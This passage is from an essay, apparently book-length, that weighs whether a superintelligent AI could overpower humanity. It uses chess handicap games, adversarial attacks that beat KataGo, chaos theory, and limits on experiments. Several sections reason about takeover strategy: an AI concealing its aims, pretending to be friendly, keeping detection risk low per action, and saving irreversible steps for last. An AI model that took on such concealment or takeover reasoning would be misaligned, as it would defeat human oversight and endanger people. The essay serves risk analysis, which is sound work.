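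The handicap helps a player much more when they have time to think. Against top-50 grandmasters in blitz, Leela without a rook performed like a player rated 2,909, but in the long Jerusalem games it performed like one rated 2,321. Kaufman estimates that in long games Leela would be evenly matched with a player rated 2,400 who has an extra rook, or one rated 2,600 who has an extra knight. If he is right, a world-class player rated 2,800 should average about 0.91 points per game against Leela with an extra rook and 0.76 with an extra knight. Grandmaster Joel Benjamin beat Leela in a slow match with an extra knight, though *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* describes the result as close enough that beating grandmasters at that handicap is a realistic goal for the bot.

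In games lasting a few minutes, superhuman skill has made up for a missing rook against almost everyone, and for a missing queen against most people. In games lasting hours, it has not made up for even a missing knight against the strongest grandmasters. When Leela starts with no bishops or knights, even a near-beginner can beat it. One person who had played perhaps fifteen normal games of chess did so in about ten tries.

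Games in which the engine starts without its queen are the most instructive. According to *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (2025), a survey of blitz games found that the break-even rating against Leela without its queen was 2,767 on the website Lichess. titotal's Lichess blitz rating was 1,200. By the Elo formula, titotal would score about one point in 8,000 games against Leela, after winning nine in ten against Stockfish. That is a crude extrapolation, and titotal would do better in slower games. Stockfish was already superhuman, but Leela's developers had trained it to beat people from a bad position. If we see an AI fail from a weak position, we should ask whether anyone has trained it to play from one.

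An extra piece is also worth more to someone who knows how to use it. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the rank below grandmaster, but only about 50 when the weaker player is an average eight-year-old. In an otherwise even match, the knight would raise the master's expected score from 0.5 to 0.997 and the child's from 0.5 to 0.57. In a conflict with an AI, humanity would start with nearly all the factories, soldiers and power stations. How much these helped us would depend on whether we were more like the master or the eight-year-old.

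### The hole in KataGo

Weaker players have also beaten a superhuman program without a head start by finding something it does badly. In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, trying to surround territory and each other's stones. KataGo is the strongest Go program that anyone can download.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, which they called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo, and it could use the copy's neural network to find out how the copy would reply in any position. The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. It won by tricking KataGo into ending the game too early under the scoring rules that computers use. When the researchers prevented KataGo from making that mistake, the adversary lost all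 of its next 1,000 games.

The researchers trained another adversary against the repaired program. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then surrounds the ring. KataGo typically rates its chance of winning above 99 percent until shortly before it loses the ring, often until the move before. The adversary won 97 percent of 1,000 games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human level. When KataGo searched so deeply that each move would take over an hour on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72 percent of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

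KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, human amateurs easily beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't describe a circle like this, because each player has a single number and the player with the higher number is always the favourite. A rating lead measured against ordinary opponents is therefore a poor guide to how a player will do against an opponent that has studied its weaknesses.

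People can use the trick without a computer's help. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned it from the adversary's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. He won even after giving the bot nine free stones, a head start with which a professional would almost never lose to anyone. But although Go players had been practising with KataGo since 2019, the researchers knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before their program found it.

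KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022, and the original adversary stopped winning. After more training, it won 47 percent of games against an updated version. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences:

- *Studying examples.* KataGo kept training on ring positions. A new adversary still beat the version of May 2024 in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched deeply. Another adversary beat the version of December 2023 in 91 percent of games at a lower setting, using a new trick in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones.
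- *Repeated rounds of attack and defence.* After nine rounds, the defended program beat all the earlier adversaries. A fresh one, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computing power, won 81 percent of games at a modest search setting but only 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much.
- *A different kind of network.* The researchers trained a new program of professional strength on a vision transformer, a design unlike KataGo's. An adversary beat it in 78 percent of games, again with a ring.

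Pelrine learned one of the later ring attacks too, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the researchers' website. KataGo's developer explains in a comment on *Beyond the Board* that the weakness was so hard to remove because the program learns by playing itself, and rings rarely appear in those games. Rings also come in an enormous number of varieties, and practice with some doesn't teach the program to handle the rest.

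These experiments ended in 2024, and KataGo has kept training since. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the top-ranked human player, beat it 2–1 by more conventional means. He started each game with two extra stones, worth about 17 points according to *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) in the Chinese newspaper Yangcheng Evening News. He lost the first game badly. In the second he chose an opening that quickly filled part of the board, leaving KataGo less room to catch up, and won by 4.5 points after nearly five hours. He won the third by 11.5 points, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had five hours, while the organisers limited KataGo to 20 seconds a move and stopped it from calculating during his turns. Without a head start, top human players had lost to AI 4–1 in 2016 and 3–0 in 2017.

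### Where extra skill stops helping

A superintelligence playing tic-tac-toe (noughts and crosses) against a careful ten-year-old would have an expected score of 0.5, the same as another careful ten-year-old would. The child already plays perfectly, so no one can have a higher rating than hers under the formula.

Chess has far more room for improvement. titotal and Stockfish are more than six 400-point steps apart. But even chess may have a ceiling. The best engines draw with each other so often from the normal starting position that tournament organisers make them begin from lopsided openings. Go players used to say that a top professional would need about three extra stones to play against God. Shin's win against KataGo with two extra stones suggests that the gap between the best human and perfect play is finite, but it doesn't prove the players right, since KataGo doesn't play perfectly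 and had only 20 seconds.

A conflict between an AI and humanity would include some contests in which extra skill soon stops helping and others in which it keeps helping up to a very high level. Intelligence doesn't help anyone guess a random 20-digit password in three attempts. Inventing weapons is at the other extreme, since people have kept finding better ones for thousands of years. The capacity claim holds only if enough of the contests that matter are of the second kind.

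Chance also limits how high a skilled player can score. Suppose a coin toss decides one game in ten and skill decides the rest. A player with a lead of 800 points would then score about 0.94 instead of 0.99, as if her lead were only about 480. Even a perfect player would score no more than 0.95, which is what a lead of about 510 points gives in an ordinary game. In the real world, however, a good planner can often choose a plan that depends less on luck, or wait until the odds improve.

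The weaker side may also be able to reduce the options open to both sides. In the discussion below Kaufman's report on Nakamura, Pablo Restrepo, an amateur with a modest Lichess rating, posted three draws against Leela in which Leela played without a rook. He locked the pawns together so that neither side could get through, then moved his king back and forth between two squares until the game was drawn. Leela's settings make it fairly likely to accept a draw when it is behind, which may have helped him. Still, it is easier for people to stop an AI from winning than to defeat it.

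### How a real conflict differs

Restrepo's method works because Leela can't add pieces except by getting a pawn to the far side of the board, which rarely happens. An AI that began with very little could earn money, rent computers and recruit people while its opponents stayed on the defensive. A stalemate would then favour whichever side was growing faster. People could add resources too, and they start with far more of them. titotal also remarks that intelligence would be little help against a missile heading for the AI's servers.

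Chess players can also see the whole board. An AI might hide that it was working against people, and people who don't know they have an opponent won't use their advantages against it. titotal lists secrecy, betrayal and new technology among the things that favour the more intelligent side. Secrecy can also help the less intelligent side. If a company monitors its AI in ways the AI doesn't know about, the AI can't reliably plan around them, just as even the best poker player can't see her opponent's cards.

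The time available to think matters in both settings. If an AI thinks a thousand times faster than people and can force them to act quickly, Leela's blitz results are a better guide than the long games in Jerusalem. If people can make every important step wait for a human decision, the long games are more relevant, and an extra rook was worth about 600 points more in those games than in blitz.

The Go attacks are harder to apply to a superintelligence. Wang and colleagues trained their adversary against a copy of KataGo that never changed, and the adversary could lose as often as necessary. AI developers can similarly run a system as many times as they like before releasing it, to look for its weaknesses. Some weaknesses also carry over between systems. The adversary won 6 percent of its games against Leela Zero, a superhuman Go program it had never trained against. But the same attack keeps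 working on KataGo until somebody retrains it, while a superintelligence might learn from the first attempt.

Most of the humans who won had lost first. Xiong had a losing record after his first day, Shin lost his opening game, and titotal took about 50 games to win one with an extra rook. People might get no second attempt against an AI that had taken control. They could practise beforehand against weaker systems, although someone who had practised against Stockfish without its queen would have been badly prepared for Leela.

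## Limits on prediction and on long plans

A chess engine can plan many moves ahead because the rules fix exactly what each move does, but few actions outside a game are so reliable. Some critics of the capacity claim argue that much of what matters in the real world is impossible to foresee, however intelligent the forecaster, so even a superintelligence couldn't carry out the elaborate schemes that people imagine. The machine-learning researcher Neil Lawrence, whom Sotala (2016) quotes in *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?*, thinks that forecasts usually become so uncertain beyond some point in the future that more computing power doesn't improve them.

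### How small errors grow

A system is *chaotic* when small errors in our knowledge of it grow exponentially. Suppose a forecaster measures its starting state with an error δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, her error is about δe^(λt). Her forecast is useful until the error reaches Δ, the largest she can tolerate, and solving for t gives her forecast horizon:

T ≈ (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

Because of the logarithm, better measurement extends a forecast surprisingly little. Suppose errors grow tenfold at each step and she can tolerate an error of one metre. If she measures to the nearest millimetre, she can forecast three steps ahead. With an instrument a million times more precise, she can forecast nine. Another million-fold improvement would mean measuring to about the width of a proton, and it would add only six more steps. A superintelligence might build better instruments than ours,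 but it couldn't reduce λ just by thinking harder.

The formula is only a rough guide to real systems. *Predictability*, a review of the physics, calls it too naive, partly because λ is an average and errors grow faster at some times than at others. The formula also describes vanishingly small errors, and real errors are larger. In a system with both fast and slow processes, λ mostly reflects the fast ones, and large errors may grow at a completely different rate, as *An extension of the Lyapunov analysis for the predictability problem* explains. For example, a forecast of individual gusts goes wrong within minutes, but a forecast of the storm around them can be good for days. So knowing that a system is chaotic doesn't tell us how far ahead someone can forecast the parts they care about.

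### Twelve bounces of a pinball

*AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a wiki page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, uses pinball as its example of a task too hard for anyone. Neither a person nor a superintelligence can predict where a pinball will go after more than a few bounces.

Imagine a ball bouncing between three round bumpers, each with a radius of 2 centimetres, set 5 centimetres apart. If the ball lands slightly to one side of where we expected, it meets the curved surface at a slightly different angle, and the reflection doubles that difference. When the ball reaches the next bumper, the error in its position has grown by a factor of at least 2L/R, where L is the gap and R is the radius, which is five in this case.

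Suppose the initial error is the width of an atom, about a ten-billionth of a metre. Each bounce multiplies it by 5, so twelve bounces multiply it by about 244 million, to 2.4 centimetres. That is more than the radius of a bumper, so a ball that we expected to hit one in the middle might miss it. No launcher could make the initial error much smaller, because the ball and the bumpers consist of jiggling atoms.

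People still get very good at pinball. A skilled player traps the ball on a flipper, then shoots it up a ramp that scores points and returns the ball to her. She keeps it away from the bumpers as much as she can. AI Impacts accepts that an AI could beat people in the same way, or by reacting faster. Someone willing to break the rules could also get a high score by opening the back of the machine. The calculation therefore shows a limit on how well anyone can predict where the ball will be, but the score depends on such predictions much less than one would expect.

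### What a superintelligence couldn't know

*Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson 2023), an essay for AI Impacts, gives the best-known version of the argument. It considers a mind with unlimited memory and computing power that still has to obey the laws of physics, since whatever is impossible for that mind is impossible for any lesser one. Heninger and Johnson argue that nobody can know exactly the position of everything and all the forces at work, and that in a chaotic system approximate knowledge allows accurate predictions for only a short time. They are replying to Laplace, who wrote in 1814 that an intelligence that knew all this could calculate the whole future.

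Their standard example is the weather. They say that after about ten days, detailed simulations do worse than looking up the average weather for that place and time of year. The limit may be further off. Vonich and Hakim (*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, 2025) searched for the starting conditions that would have given the machine-learning model GraphCast its best forecasts for 2020. The improved conditions cut its average error at ten days by 86 percent, and its forecasts kept some skill for more than 30 days. When they gave the same conditions to a different model, the error fell by at most 21 percent, so much of the gain probably came from cancelling out GraphCast's own mistakes. They also don't know whether anyone could find such conditions in time to use them. Still, people have been too confident about where the limit is, which a mathematical proof that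 one exists does not show.

Forecasters can often predict the statistics of a chaotic system even when they can't predict the details. Nobody knows whether it will rain in London on a particular March day three years from now, but we know roughly how often it rains there in March. Heninger and Johnson warn that in some systems the statistics also change unpredictably. A superintelligence might find patterns that we have missed, but it couldn't recover information that chaos has destroyed.

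*Chaos in Humans* (AI Impacts, 2023) argues that the human brain may be partly chaotic, which would make people harder to manipulate. It finds mixed evidence at every scale, from single cells to whole societies. The retina responds regularly to a light that flashes fewer than nine times a second, but chaotically above fifteen flashes a second. The part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell is normally chaotic and becomes regular when the rabbit recognises a smell. Recordings of the whole human brain are clearly chaotic during an epileptic seizure, but researchers disagree about whether ordinary brain activity is chaotic or just noisy.

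Where a brain is chaotic, errors grow large in less than a second, so even the best possible copy of someone's brain would soon stop matching the original. Without this limit, an AI might simulate a guard, try thousands of messages on the simulation, and send the real guard the one that worked. If the copy diverges within seconds, the AI has to rely on rules of thumb about how people behave.

But human con artists have only ever had rules of thumb, and many of them make a good living. A swindler can win his victim's trust over a month without predicting what she will say next, and if he fails, he can try her neighbour. AI Impacts suggests checking how effective the most capable brainwashing has been, but had not done so when it published its page. For now, chaos is a good reason to doubt that an AI could control everything a person does, but a poor reason to doubt that it could persuade them.

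Critics also think the essay confuses the fact that a superintelligence wouldn't be omniscient with the claim that it would be only slightly better than us. Millions of digital Einsteins couldn't predict next year's weather, but together they would be far more capable than any organisation that exists today. Heninger and Johnson agree that many tasks could be done much better than humans do them, so they and the critics mostly disagree about how many of the tasks that matter are like pinball.

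Sotala argues that prediction has real limits, but that we have no reason to think people are close to them. His evidence is a forecasting tournament with questions such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a certain date. Forecasters received a score, where 0 is perfect and random guessing gets 0.5. In the first year the best forecasters, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were at 100 days. They were ordinary people without access to secrets, so it would be odd if nobody could ever do better.

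The same literature also gives reason to doubt plans that span decades. In an earlier study, the psychologist Philip Tetlock found that experts' long-term political forecasts were no better than those of people who just read the newspapers. Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, whom Sotala cites, concluded that such forecasting is impossible. To illustrate, they asked what the twentieth century would have been like if the fertilised eggs that became Hitler, Stalin and Mao had been female. But they put war in a different category, along with poker. Both are very uncertain, but better decisions still reliably improve the chances of success. An AI in a conflict with humanity would face a problem more like poker than like forecasting the year 2100.

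### Correcting instead of predicting

Speed and strength can both take the place of prediction. You can balance a broom upright on your palm without knowing which way it will lean ten seconds from now, because you watch it and move your hand before the lean gets too big. If you could look only once every two seconds, you would need a forecast that nobody can make. If you gripped the handle instead, you would hardly need to watch the broom at all. A controller needs to predict only as far ahead as her next correction, provided that correction is strong enough to undo whatever has gone wrong since the last one.

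Fusion researchers do this with something much less stable than a broom. A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot, electrically charged gas. Stretching the plasma vertically helps it keep its heat but also makes it unstable, so any drift up or down speeds up. Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained a small neural network to run all 19 control coils of a Swiss tokamak. In one experiment the instability had a growth rate of more than 1.4 kilohertz, fast enough for an uncorrected error of a thousandth of a millimetre to grow to more than a metre in a hundredth of a second. But the network adjusted the coils 10,000 times a second, so an error could grow by only about 15 percent between adjustments. The plasma's shape stayed within about 1.6 centimetres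 of the target.

The researchers did need to understand the plasma. They trained the network in a detailed simulator, which had to predict correctly what the plasma would do over the next fraction of a millisecond. The forecast could be that short because the control was fast.

Fast control doesn't always work, either. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak*, Xing, Ma and colleagues (2026) report that a learned controller at this Chinese tokamak typically kept the plasma within 1 to 5 millimetres of its target position. But in an earlier series of 251 runs, 95 ended in a disruption, a sudden loss of the plasma. Vertical drift caused 77 percent of these disruptions.

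An AI that wanted to steer people would often have to wait for them, because it could correct course only as fast as information reached it and its actions took effect. However fast it thought, it wouldn't learn the result of an election until people had voted. It would also need to intervene in the right places. AI Impacts calculates that completely controlling a chaotic brain would take precise adjustments inside it more than once a second, and no one could make those by sending emails. Unlike plasma, people who notice that someone is steering them also start making corrections of their own.

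### Steering a country and wrecking it

The writer Richard Hanania applied the argument to politics in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?* (2023). The title refers to the Chinese Communist Party and to Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Hanania said he was a novice on AI and had little confidence in his argument. He thinks intelligence has rapidly diminishing returns on most problems, because they are either so easy that everyone can solve them or so hard that no one can. He says, for example, that no level of intelligence would get Xi Jinping to resign and pursue a career in American football. Someone with an IQ of 120 will probably have more sensible ideas about how to bring democracy to China than someone with an IQ of 80, but he doubts that an IQ of 160 would add much.

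Hanania argues that societies contain too many interactions for anyone to model. A party of three people has three pairs of guests who might get on or quarrel, while a party of six has fifteen. An AI could become superhuman at chess by playing against itself because a simulated game of chess is a real game, but a simulated China could behave differently from the real one. Hanania argues that the AI would have to test its simulation against reality, which would require the control over reality that it was trying to get.

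He overstates that last point. Meteorologists test their models against the weather every day without controlling it, and an AI could test a model of politics against history and the daily news. But it would have trouble predicting events that have no precedent, such as how governments would respond to an AI trying to overthrow them.

Hanania considers an AI with no master plan, which outwits whoever is in front of it, much as a controller corrects a plasma. He argues that each opponent would be harder than the last. An AI that can manipulate a few engineers may not be able to take over a state, and one that can take over a state may not be able to take over the world. The longer it takes, the more time people have to respond. He concludes that a really intelligent paperclip maximiser might foresee this and settle for making its company more efficient.

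In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, the computer scientists Barak and Edelman also think that superior information processing helps most with tasks whose results people can judge fairly soon, such as designing a bridge, and least with strategies that take years. As some evidence, they cite Swedish army entrance tests, on which men who became doctors had scored about 1.2 standard deviations above average, compared with about 0.85 for the heads of large companies and 0.6 for mayors. If this kind of ability were the key to long-term leadership, they would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 percent.

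AI Impacts is sympathetic to the argument but doesn't think its conclusion follows. The Swedish pattern could also arise if leaders need charisma as well as intelligence and few people have a great deal of both, whereas an AI might. Even in a chaotic situation, intelligence helps with finding the best rules of thumb and working out how to apply them. AI Impacts thinks the argument shows that a superintelligence's advantage in long-term strategy would be smaller than people assume, but not that it would be close to zero.

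In a follow-up, Hanania reports his readers' main reply, that an AI wouldn't need to work its way up through politics if it could kill people or threaten to. One reader pointed out that a president who orders a nuclear strike doesn't need a model of the millions of people it would kill. The same reader compared a complicated plan to driving from Los Angeles to New York. Nobody could predict what the thousands of other drivers on the road will all do, but you can get there by heading roughly north-east and not hitting anything in the next five seconds. Hanania conceded that complexity theory now seemed the wrong way to think about the problem, writing that "only one way of killing or threatening to kill humanity has to work."

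The readers are right that destroying takes less foresight than governing. A person has to understand a restaurant's customers, suppliers and staff to run it, but not to burn it down. Hanania may have conceded too much, though. The president can ignore the details because thousands of people have already built the weapons and agreed to obey him. An AI would first have to get into a similar position, which would still involve guards, officials and rivals whose behaviour is hard to predict. Driving across America is also easy partly because other drivers want to avoid collisions.

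### Twenty steps in a row

Even if an AI can handle each situation as it comes, a plan with many necessary steps gives it many chances to fail. Suppose a student has to pass twenty exams to qualify as an accountant and has a 95 percent chance of passing each one. If the results are independent, her chance of passing them all at the first attempt is 0.95 to the twentieth power, or about 36 percent. If she can resit each exam once, with the same chance of passing, she has only a one in 400 chance of failing any given exam twice. Her chance of qualifying is then 0.9975 to the twentieth power, or about 95 percent.

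| Chance of success at each step | All twenty steps, no retries | All twenty steps, one independent retry each |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1% | 44% |
| 95% | 36% | 95% |
| 99% | 82% | 99.8% |

People who multiply the probabilities of each step in a takeover can make almost any plan look hopeless if they ignore retries. The same calculation would make an ordinary career look hopeless. The result also depends heavily on how reliable each step is. A better planner would have better odds at each step and would look for a plan with fewer steps. A plan with five steps, each 95 percent likely to succeed, works 77 percent of the time even without retries.

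Three things can prevent a successful retry. Someone may notice the failure and stop the plan, as when a burglar's first attempt at the lock wakes the dog. The step may be irreversible, like offering a bribe to an honest official. Or the second attempt may fail for the same reason as the first. If the student failed tax law because her textbook was out of date, a resit won't help until she discovers the problem. For a plan of twenty steps, with a 95 percent chance of success per attempt and one retry per step, the chance of completing the plan falls from 95 percent to 59 percent if half of all failures have a cause that would also defeat the second attempt. It falls to the same figure if half of all failures instead alert someone who ends the plan.

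Shared causes can also help a planner. If all twenty steps depended on whether one security team was paying attention, they would tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where they always did, the chance of completing all twenty would be the same as the chance of completing one, 95 percent, even without any retries. To estimate an AI's chances, we would need to know what the steps have in common, and multiplying twenty separate guesses leaves that out.

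Barak and Edelman add that long plans are hard to learn by trial and error. If every step might lead to a dead end, a learner's chance of reaching the reward shrinks exponentially with the length of the plan. AlphaZero could go back to an earlier position in a game of Go and try something else, but nobody can return a country to an earlier state. An AI might get around this by mastering short tasks separately and then combining them, as people do, though it still couldn't rehearse the whole plan.

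### Plans that must stay secret

The need for secrecy makes a long plan even less likely to succeed, because a step that achieves its purpose can still reveal the AI's aims to people who would then switch it off. Suppose each action carries a 1 percent chance of giving the AI away. It would get through 100 actions undiscovered about 37 percent of the time, or about 90 percent of the time if it cut the risk to 0.1 percent per action. Running a thousand copies would help the AI think and work, but it would make hiding much harder. If each copy took 100 actions, at least one of the 100,000 would almost certainly give the plan away, even at the lower risk.

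The same goes for the long chains of events in some stories about superintelligence. AI Impacts describes one in which an AI in a sealed box says something that changes your tone of voice with the next person you meet, which starts a series of events ending in factories capable of killing everyone. Chaos makes that plan impossible, because the AI would have to predict every step and couldn't intervene from inside the box if one went wrong. If it arranged to monitor events and correct them, it would have to keep acting, and each action would give someone another chance to notice.

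A sensible AI would therefore choose steps that look innocent. If it fails to win a contract or impress its users, nobody is alarmed and it can try again. Patel attributes power mainly to authority and trust, and an AI could acquire a good deal of both by being useful. It would leave anything irreversible or obviously hostile until the end. If eighteen of the twenty steps allow one retry and the last two allow none, a 95 percent chance of success on each attempt gives the whole plan about an 86 percent chance. This is roughly the strategy in Bostrom's scenario, where the AI pretends to be friendly until it is ready to act.

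People can use the same arithmetic against the AI. Kraus complained that each obstacle in the story of Sable could have been harder. The effects of small improvements multiply. If better security lowered the AI's chance of success at each of twenty steps from 95 percent to 80 percent, its chance of completing them all would fall from 95 percent to 44 percent with one retry per step, and from 36 percent to about 1 percent with no retries. Defenders wouldn't need any single obstacle that a superintelligence couldn't overcome, as long as the obstacles were independent and the AI couldn't find a shorter route.

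## Limits set by experiments, time and materials

Some steps in a takeover plan might depend on technology that nobody has invented yet. Critics object that invention takes experiments, equipment and materials as well as thought, and that intelligence doesn't make cells grow faster or chemicals arrive sooner. An AI could finish its thinking in an afternoon and then wait months for experimental results.

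### The shopping trip

Yudkowsky and Soares accept part of this. In *Won’t AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, a page of their online supplement, they describe a shopper who spends three hours buying groceries, two of them riding to the shop and back on a horse. If she swaps the horse for a car that is ten times faster, the journey takes 12 minutes, but she still needs an hour to choose her food. The whole trip takes 1.2 hours, only 2.5 times faster than before. Even instant travel would make it only three times faster.

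Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only part of a computer's work. If a share *p* of a job becomes *s* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

For the shopping trip, *p* is 2/3 and *s* is 10, so the speed-up is 1/0.4, or 2.5. The speed-up stays below 1/(1 − *p*), which is 3 here, however large *s* becomes.

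*p* is the share of a research project's time spent on thinking. The table shows how much faster the whole project gets when only the thinking speeds up.

| Share of time spent thinking | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Thinking 10,000 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 91 | 99 |

Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to think at least 10,000 times faster than people. But if even a tenth of the time people take on a project is waiting that faster thinking can't shorten, a mind 10,000 times faster than ours would finish hardly any sooner than one 1,000 times faster.

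Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews in which five researchers from leading AI companies were asked to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster than the original. The company would then have 900 times as much thinking, but the researchers guessed that AI progress would be only 2 to 20 times faster, because experiments would still take computing power and time. By Amdahl's formula, about half of the work can't be hurried if the speed-up is 2, and about 5 percent can't if it is 20. Five people's guesses are weak evidence, and AI research is relatively easy to speed up because most of its experiments run on computers. One of the researchers said that robotics and work on proteins need data from the physical world, which would arrive extremely slowly compared with the thinking.

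### Fewer trips to the shop

Amdahl's formula assumes that the slow part of the job stays the same. A sensible shopper would shorten that part by buying a month's food at once or having it delivered. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a fast thinker to do the equivalent with experiments. It might realise that old results already contain the answer, or think of a quicker test. It could run many rough tests side by side, or change several things in one complicated test and separate their effects afterwards. It could also build instruments that test faster.

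Sometimes the AI could skip the experiment that would show which theory is true and make something that works either way. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers did this with GPS satellites, whose clocks had one setting that used Einstein's theory and another that didn't.

We can add this reply to the formula by dividing the waiting time by a factor *k*:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p)/k + p/s)

A ten-year project might consist of nine years of thinking and one year of waiting. A mind that is a thousand times faster does the thinking in about three days, so the project takes a year and three days. If the mind also learns enough from each experiment to need only a fifth of the waiting, the project takes about 11 weeks. Once thinking takes almost no time, nearly all further progress comes from raising *k*, the factor by which the waiting is reduced, so much of the disagreement is about how large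 *k* can get.

Yudkowsky and Soares cite the Human Genome Project as evidence that clever people can speed up research a lot. Its planners expected it to take 15 years, but researchers finished in 13, after mapping most of the genome in the last two years with better methods and equipment. The tools improved dramatically, but they took years to develop. An AI that needed faster instruments would also have to spend time building them.

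Space probes are a better example for Yudkowsky and Soares. Software engineers can release a program that half works and fix it later. Nobody can repair a probe on its way to Saturn, so its engineers think much harder before launch, and many probes work the first time. But the engineers use parts whose behaviour other people have measured over many years, and they shake, heat and freeze the finished probe on the ground. Careful thought greatly reduces the number of launches they need, but they still have to run tests.

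### Three frames of an apple

The size of *k* depends partly on how much a mind can learn from a single observation. Yudkowsky's best-known argument that it could learn a great deal is his 2008 short story "That Alien Message". In the story, the average person has an IQ of 140 on today's scale. One night the stars begin to brighten and dim, one star each second, and people realise that the pattern is a binary message. The flickering stops after about four million bits. The leading theory is that the message is a picture of a five-dimensional world, and a second picture that arrives ten years later fits this theory.

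Humanity eventually works out that it lives in a simulation, and that the aliens running it are slow and not very bright. People learn to talk to the aliens, get onto their internet and trick one alien into making tiny machines that humanity controls. Humans have had aeons to plan this, but only three days have passed for the aliens since the conversation began.

The humans in the story stand for an AI, and the aliens stand for us. Yudkowsky argues that even Einstein learned far less from his data than he could have. He adds that a superintelligence watching a falling apple by webcam would seriously consider general relativity by the third frame, though it might still prefer Newton's theory.

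titotal, the blogger who played chess against Stockfish, is also a computational physicist and thinks that this claim is wrong, or at least misleading. According to Newton, any two masses attract each other. But if the webcam shows two apples falling, they fall side by side and don't visibly move together. If they weigh 100 grams each and hang half a metre apart, their gravity pulls each of them about a billionth of a metre towards the other in ten seconds. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple several billion times harder. To explain the fall by gravity, the AI would have to suppose that there is an object out of shot with more than a trillion trillion times the mass of anything it can see. It would be simpler to suppose that the ground attracts things, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship.

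The spaceship idea has some merit, because Einstein began his work on general relativity from the thought that gravity and steady acceleration feel the same to someone inside a closed room. A superintelligence might well include something like his theory in a list of possible theories, and Yudkowsky claims little more than that. But such a list isn't much use for building anything until evidence narrows it down. Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory in 1798, using lead balls weighing about 160 kilograms, a delicate balance and an enclosure to keep out draughts. titotal argues that nobody could collect such data by accident.

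titotal illustrates the essay with a picture of an apple and another of some grass, and then reveals that both are computer graphics. The programs that made them contain neither Newton's theory nor Einstein's, so a mind that confidently deduced either from the pictures would be wrong about the world they came from.

Yudkowsky and Soares use Einstein as evidence that a good enough mind needs few experiments. They point out that careful thinkers had good reason to believe his theory before astronomers photographed starlight bending around the sun in 1919, because it explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory couldn't. They are right, and the example shows that a great thinker can find more in old data than anyone else has. But Einstein could do without a new experiment because astronomers had already measured the oddity, which amounts to about a hundredth of a degree per century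 and took many decades of telescope observations to detect.

Interpreting results better also helps only up to a limit when the results are simple. Suppose a researcher has a billion possible designs and exactly one works. If each experiment lets her rule out a quarter of the remaining designs, she needs about 72 experiments. A perfect reasoner who gets a yes-or-no answer each time can rule out half, and needs 30. Doing much better than that requires experiments that return more information, and those usually take better equipment.

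### A genius raised by Aristotle

*It's Time to Take Existential Risk from AI Seriously*, a reply to the AI policy writer Dean Ball, describes a different thought experiment that he proposed. Aristotle raises a baby in ancient Greece who is certain to grow up with an enormous IQ. Ball doubts that the child would reinvent all of modern science. The reply agrees, because even an extreme intelligence needs something to work with. *Limits to Learning* argues more generally that data sets a fundamental limit to what we call intelligence. The child would also have no telescope, accurate clock or pure chemicals, and one lifetime would be a short time to develop them all.

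As the reply points out, a superintelligence would start from a much better position. In its thought experiment, an alien mind in a data centre holds much of what humanity has written. The rest of the world freezes while 10,000 copies of the mind each think ten times faster than a person. In one day they do 100,000 days of thinking, or about 274 years' worth. According to the reply, they would probably make many discoveries that people have missed because half of the idea was in a medical journal and half in a physics journal.

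The copies would probably find some connections between fields. But if the rest of the world is frozen, its laboratories are too, so no copy can learn the result of a new experiment. In one of the reply's own examples, researchers realised that an asteroid might have killed the dinosaurs after a physicist applied nuclear methods to a layer of clay that geologists had studied for years. He connected two fields, but he also had to measure the clay.

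Ball's other worry is knowledge that nobody has written down. Much of what the Taiwanese company TSMC knows about making advanced chips exists only in the practised habits of its employees. According to the reply, an AI could steal such secrets or pay for them, and at least eight Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Stolen knowledge did save Soviet scientists a lot of time. However, the Soviet Union had a detailed description of the American bomb in 1945 and didn't test its own until 1949, largely because it first had to find enough uranium and build reactors.

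Ball concluded that an AI catastrophe on that scale was highly unlikely. According to a comment on *what if superintelligence is just weak*, he has since become more worried and now says AI presents catastrophic risks.

### Molecular nanotechnology

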